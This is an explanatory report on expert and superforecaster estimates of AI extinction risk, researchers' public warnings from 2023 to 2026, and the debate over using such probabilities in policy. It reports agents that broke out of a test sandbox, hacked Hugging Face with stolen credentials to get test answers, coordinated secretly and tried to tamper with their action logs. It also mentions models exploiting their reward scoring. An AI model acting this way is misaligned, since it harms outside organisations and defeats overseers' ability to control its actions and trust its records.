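The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is nearly eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is between five and six times as high. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is one in 5,000 and the superforecasters' is one in a million, a ratio of 200. The expert medians come from only about 30 AI specialists.

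Karger points out that the ratio between the estimates matters most for some decisions and the difference in percentage points for others. An official who multiplies the probability of extinction by the harm it would cause will get a figure eight times as large using the experts' median as using the superforecasters'. An official who wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% would have to act on the experts' estimate of 12%, but not on the superforecasters' 2.13%.

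The experts and the other group agreed about natural risks. Both put extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004% by 2100, and both could draw on evidence such as scientists' estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. They had little evidence of that kind for man-made dangers, so a person's general outlook seems to have influenced their estimates more. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks.

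Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when an embarrassing result was further off. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those participants expected the danger to come later.

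Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, some participants blamed the format, complaining of slow exchanges in comment threads and of team loyalties that made people stubborn. Many participants also dropped out. One commenter, citing the full report, put the rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

Both groups may also have been unrepresentative. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which could have raised the experts' estimates. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the risks were negligible, so the superforecasters' median may also be higher than it would have been if they had joined.

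### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasting tournaments normally judge people by comparing their probabilities with what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Over many days, the best strategy is to report the probability one believes.

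Scoring forecasts for accuracy does not encourage honest answers about extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who said 3% will score 0.0009, one who said 0.38% will score about 0.00001, and one who said zero will get a perfect score of zero. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to receive a prize. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore answer zero, whatever they believe.

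Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either, because the probability of survival is 97% if the experts are right and 99.62% if the superforecasters are, so observing survival would shift the odds between the two by less than 3%. Researchers would need to observe something like a hundred separate worlds to tell which group was right. Karger adds that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how well people can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred.

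*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes supplementing ordinary scores by testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. In one such method, reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If the other group is skilled and conscientious, the best way to predict its median should be to work out the right answer.

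Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate how rewarding forecasters for matching one another could go wrong. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could win by all writing zero without doing any work, all writing 100 million after a quick web search, or all writing 500 million after serious modelling. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the modelling, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the other two can be sure of matching only by doing the modelling too.

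In a randomised experiment, Karger and Monrad's team found that people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group that was not accountable for accuracy. The experiment used questions with checkable answers, on which careful people tend to reach the truth by following the evidence. There is much less evidence about extinction, and people might converge because they read the same books or belong to the same community.

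In the 2022 tournament, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Those who predicted these medians most accurately were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all experts.

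This would favour the lower estimates if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the distant future well, but nobody has shown that they do. The top fifth of experts was also only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small circle whose members often discuss forecasts together. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well.

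### Looking for the source of the disagreement

A second way to address the scoring problem is to find a proxy, a question that will be answered within a few years and whose answer should change people's minds about the long-term risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI to search for such questions over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts.

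This time the question was about existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

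Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Differences in short-term expectations explained little of it either. One of the best proxy questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on participants' estimates of how much each answer would change their minds, learning the answer would on average close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

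The sceptics gave such a finding a probability of about 1%, according to Karger, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without a model showing these abilities.

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Some sceptics thought that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people, and that killing everyone would remain difficult even for very advanced AI.

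The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in human well-being to very low levels. Because the organisers widened the list of harms as well as the period, the two groups may still disagree about extinction itself. Even so, much of their dispute is about when AI will become dangerous.

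Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to broader differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived and was readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle these differences.

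The gap in probabilities may matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

METR and the institute tried another proxy in a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). In it, 8 forecasters who specialise in AI and 10 superforecasters predicted what would happen to society if AI began to speed up its own development. These samples are too small to show what either group thinks in general.

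### The first forecasts come due

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

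| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

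Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and expecting nothing unusual works well on those. A good score on such questions is a poor measure of a person's ability to foresee something unprecedented.

The results are a good reason to trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, and they weaken any low estimate of extinction that depends on slow progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because only some participants answered.)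 If superforecasters were wrong only about timing, their answers suggest a risk of around 1%, more than four times their original estimate but a sixth of the experts'.

The errors do not imply that the extinction forecasts were too low by a similar factor. Participants who gave low estimates also argued that millions of people live in remote places, that humans would fight back and that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. An AI winning a medal in mathematics does not test those claims. The four results in the table are also not independent, because they all resulted from the same advance in language models.

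The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. This is not surprising, because people who disagreed about extinction had made similar short-term forecasts, so there was little difference in accuracy to find between them. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

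### A panel that repeats its questions

A tournament records opinion at one moment, and participants in this one made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow opinion over three years. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute also puts many of the same questions to members of the public. The panel receives new questions about once a month, and the institute repeats some of them later to see whose views have changed.

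The institute had to correct one of the panel's first results. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description came closest to what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute initially reported as the probability of rapid progress.

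Readers on an online forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who was certain that "rapid" would lose, with 23% of the vote to a majority for "moderate", would answer 23%. So would a panellist who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody would. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, so that the 23% now refers to the share of panellists expected to choose "rapid". Even a vote for "rapid" would mean only that it fitted better than the other two descriptions, not that everything in it had come true.

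The first repeated question was about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists answered on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Among people who replied both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved in nine months. Four months of organised argument in 2022 had produced no such movement, which suggests that superforecasters respond more to what AI does than to experts' arguments.

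The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' 2050 estimate excludes the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100. Including it would push the date at which the chance reaches 50% to somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

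Some forecasts already looked too cautious before the survey closed. Panellists predicted the longest software task that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May 2026, with more than seven months left, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

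The June 2026 article contains no new estimate of the risk of catastrophe or extinction. The experts gave an 11% chance that AI will be as important by 2040 as the rise of humans, but the scale does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. More than half of the experts, and about 70% of the superforecasters, expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The adversarial collaboration produced risk estimates in spring 2023, after the tournament, but from only 22 people, whom the institute had chosen because they disagreed. The median extinction estimates of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters therefore still reflect what these groups thought before ChatGPT.

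## Public warnings by AI researchers, 2023 to 2026

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI researchers have expressed concern mostly through open letters and essays, and occasionally by resigning. None of the four best-known joint statements, published between March 2023 and July 2026, gave a probability of catastrophe. In September 2026, three researchers who worked at leading AI companies or had just left one gave their own estimates, all 10% or more.

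### Four joint statements

The first statement came out on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no leading lab paused.

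The letter argued largely through questions, such as whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs or put control of civilisation at risk. Someone worried about only one of these could sign. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged within days that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter, and that pranksters or opponents had added false names before the official launch.

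On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter calling for a pause. The comparison in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* suggests they may have signed the May statement because it stressed extinction but, unlike the March letter, called for no restrictions.

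In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. Because the signatories were so varied, the list is better evidence of public concern than of technical opinion.

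On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers published the fourth statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing development, but did not call for a slowdown yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

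Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to a tally reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The share among researchers was probably higher, since the staff numbers include lawyers and sales staff.

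Nate Soares, whose Harvard talk raised newcomers' estimates of the risk, thought the statement too soft. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording but defended the compromise because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was. This helps a petition succeed but makes it a poor source for estimating the risk.

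### Agents outside their tests

A week before the July statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. The models were taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment. According to Nolan, they found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

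A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had been working on the test. They were supposedly cut off from one another, but they coordinated through an improvised message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. People had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, according to an Associated Press overview, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused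 real-world harm.

These incidents are better evidence that agents can get past their developers' limits than any signature on a public warning. They bear on two of the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, the tendency to undermine control and the opportunity to do so. They are much weaker evidence about whether current agents could keep control once people noticed, since Hugging Face contained this attack on its own.

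### September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Two days later Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the first main stage in building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on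 because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Other researchers spoke up over the following weeks, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who did so in a video collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes the video.

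Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave two warnings that autumn. Chivers (2026) reports the first in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano gave the second in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Forbes Australia covered in *"Sock puppets"*. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the scoring.

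| Who | Event | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Human extinction | Next decade | 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |

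Only Coxon and Hubinger gave both a number and a date. Their figures are far above those from the 2022 tournament, in which the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 3%. Spread evenly over each period, a 10% risk in ten years is about 27 times as high per year as a 3% risk in 78 years. Christiano's shift from "meaningful" to "high" is not clear evidence of growing alarm, because he was describing different events over different periods and neither word has a fixed value. An AI takeover also would not necessarily kill everyone.

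Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He also set out a three-part plan for slowing the industry. According to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (2026), he committed Anthropic to the first part without waiting for its rivals.

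The forecast has a deadline of September 2027 at the latest, which is unusual in this field, but it will still be hard to score. Amodei predicted what a swarm could do if companies did not spend more time on safeguards, so if nothing happens by then, it could mean that he was wrong or that the safeguards worked.

Altman soon agreed that the industry should slow down, but both companies released new models the same month. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, complained to Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerated how much they needed one another's agreement. OpenAI did hold back a more powerful model. It also paused training of its most capable systems from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

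### The paper on automated AI research

The most detailed of the warnings, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), came out on 28 September. Its 22 authors, who included Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They examine what would happen if AI systems took over the research and development that produces better AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress squeezed into months or less.

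Anthropic told outsiders that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. A single developer's computers might then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

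Whether that would cause an explosion depends heavily on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research. If *r* is 1, doubling total effort makes the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work, so progress continues at the same speed. If *r* is 1.5, the workforce grows nearly threefold, and the next doubling takes about 30% less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

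Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, advances would come ten times as fast as they do today within about 18 months of full automation.

Training runs that take months, tasks that resist automation and, perhaps most seriously, limited computing power could hinder an intelligence explosion. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not set one off. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and the main text gives no probability for an explosion or for extinction.

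The proposals are more specific than those in any of the four joint statements. Governments could require companies to report standard measures, including how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide spending between people and computing. They could place auditors inside companies, much as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, or have independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally. They could control the pace by limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period, preparing ways to pause particular work in data centres, and requiring some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection. Other proposals cover emergency plans, war games and methods for verifying international agreements.

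Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. They tell policymakers to weigh the danger of an unchecked explosion against that possibility and the harm from delayed progress, but they do not do so themselves or say how low a speed limit should be. Gathering information would cost relatively little and would help determine *r*, so the reporting rules are easier to justify without a probability than a limit on capabilities is.

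### What insiders can see

A signature on any of these documents shows that someone shares a concern, but not how likely they think the harm is. People who put the chance of extinction at one in 200 and at one in three could both have signed the May 2023 sentence in good conscience. Many of the same people signed or helped write more than one of the four statements and the 2026 paper, so these are not five separate pieces of evidence. For example, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, both signed the 2023 pause letter and helped write the paper.

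The probabilities from September are more informative, but they came from three people who had chosen to speak up, not from a representative sample of company researchers. Their agreement on a figure as round as 10% may partly reflect conversations within a small community, and none of them appears to have explained how they arrived at it. The surveys are a better guide to what the field thinks, despite their low response rates. Their median estimates for extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5% or 10%.

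Insiders are more credible when they describe things they can observe. Hubinger is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he said that it does not. Pachocki can see how well OpenAI monitors its models. Neither man's job gives him comparable evidence about whether humanity will survive the next ten years, because that also depends on governments, rival companies and technology that does not exist yet.

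*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but 16 expressed doubt at some point about whether self-improvement would compound. University researchers were more sceptical than company staff, and the interviewees offered competing reasons for this. One was that company researchers have watched up close as progress repeatedly beat expectations. Others were that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join such companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. The first reason would make company researchers' views more reliable, and the other two would make them less so.

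Speaking out can carry personal risks. The Hill reported that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from airing their concerns. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, 267 of its 1,134 recorded signatories had withheld their names (akrolsmir, 2026), although two of the largest employers supported the statement. Coxon left the industry while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. His departure is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it does not make his 10% estimate more accurate.

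### Marketing, lobbying and present harms

Critics have long suspected AI companies of warning about their products' power as a way to advertise it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, made a related charge in the Australian Financial Review in October 2023. He said that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models, and that lobbyists were using the fear to argue for burdensome rules.

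Company behaviour gives the critics some support. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Even the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, advises readers to discount company insiders' predictions somewhat because hype is good for business.

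But advertising does not explain the whole pattern well. Bengio and Hinton were not selling a model. The employees who recorded videos for Palisade insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing, and some criticised their own employers in public. Reuters also reported that Anthropic planned to tell prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is limited evidence of sincerity, since companies list every serious risk in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Self-interest and honest fear can also coincide, because a rule that slowed everybody would suit both a company that feared AI and one that was ahead of its competitors.

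The warnings have started to create legal trouble for the companies. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The plaintiffs want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced systems, and they cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Such statements can help to show that executives knew of a possible danger, but they are no more useful to a judge than to anyone else for estimating its size. The suit may also make executives more guarded, and the public would then learn less about what they think.

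Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. The first work cited in the 2023 pause letter was a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, all four published a reply through the DAIR Institute, Gebru's research organisation, rejecting the letter's picture of "powerful digital minds". They wrote that the harms that mattered came from choices companies were making now, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands.

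*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, tests the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This answers the complaint for public opinion, but the experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time or research money, which are more limited than people's capacity for worry.

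### Researchers who reject the claim

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known researcher to dismiss the danger of extinction. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea was "complete B.S." He argued in part that language models were less intelligent than a house cat, lacking memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He had earlier told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, before anyone had built one.

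Later events have weakened that part of LeCun's argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a multi-step plan, and AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. The comparison with jet engines is stronger, because engineers did make them very safe by studying failures, but it applies to AI only if early failures are survivable, which LeCun's opponents doubt.

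LeCun also has an argument that does not depend on AI being weak. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They argued that humans evolved to compete for survival and status but machines did not, so a machine would have no reason to seize power unless someone gave it one. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence could supply a reason, because power is useful for almost any goal. The summer's incidents give this reply limited support. OpenAI's agents had no evolved desire for power, yet they broke into another company's servers because that helped them pass a test. However, no one has reported that they tried to keep the access once it had served its purpose.

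In a 2019 New York Times article, *We Shouldn't Be Scared by "Superintelligent A.I."*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity and still misunderstand what people wanted from it. In her view, real intelligence includes the common sense to interpret instructions properly. Many researchers who fear extinction would accept this and say that the danger is a system that understands its instructions and does something else. The agents' attempt to alter their own records looks more like this than like a misunderstanding, although behaviour alone cannot establish what a model understood.

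## Whether uncertain probabilities should guide policy

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 run from almost zero to well over 10%, even among people who have studied the question for months. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, replied that governments often regulate dangers they cannot measure. Both sides accept that the numbers are rough but disagree about what officials should do without better ones.

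### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops companies from releasing models for anyone to download owes an explanation to the people this disadvantages, and if the decision rests on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that explanation. The forecaster could draw on past cases, a theory or their own judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these justifies a forecast of extinction.

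Insurers have many past cases to work from, and even a country's exit from the eurozone resembles earlier events, such as withdrawals from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

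A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates have no bearing on whether people could control the system.

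The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%. The experts' and superforecasters' written explanations contained much the same speculation as ordinary conversations about superintelligence. Some imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cooling the planet so that its computers would run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a personal probability still needs to be based on past cases or a theory, and that the only difference is that the forecaster doesn't have to show them.

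### What a track record can show

People trust a good weather forecaster without asking for an explanation because they can check past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record could exist for rare disasters. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The rival exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet if the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. The rival loses only a little accuracy on one question in a hundred, so chance affects the scores far more than the exaggeration does.

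Exaggeration is easier to detect than the example suggests. Suppose researchers gave both forecasters the same 1,000 questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%. The rival's answers would imply that ten of the events will happen, but only about five would. That is usually enough to show who is better. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million would take tens of thousands of questions, still far fewer than a trillion. A more serious problem is that skill at forecasting rare bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over to AI. The argument about track records therefore depends mainly on the earlier point that nothing similar has happened before.

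Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and among safety researchers a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They add that one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then occurs, so an unsure forecaster has reason to estimate high. This last reason does not apply to forecasts of extinction, because nobody can score them.

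They deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low. They think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

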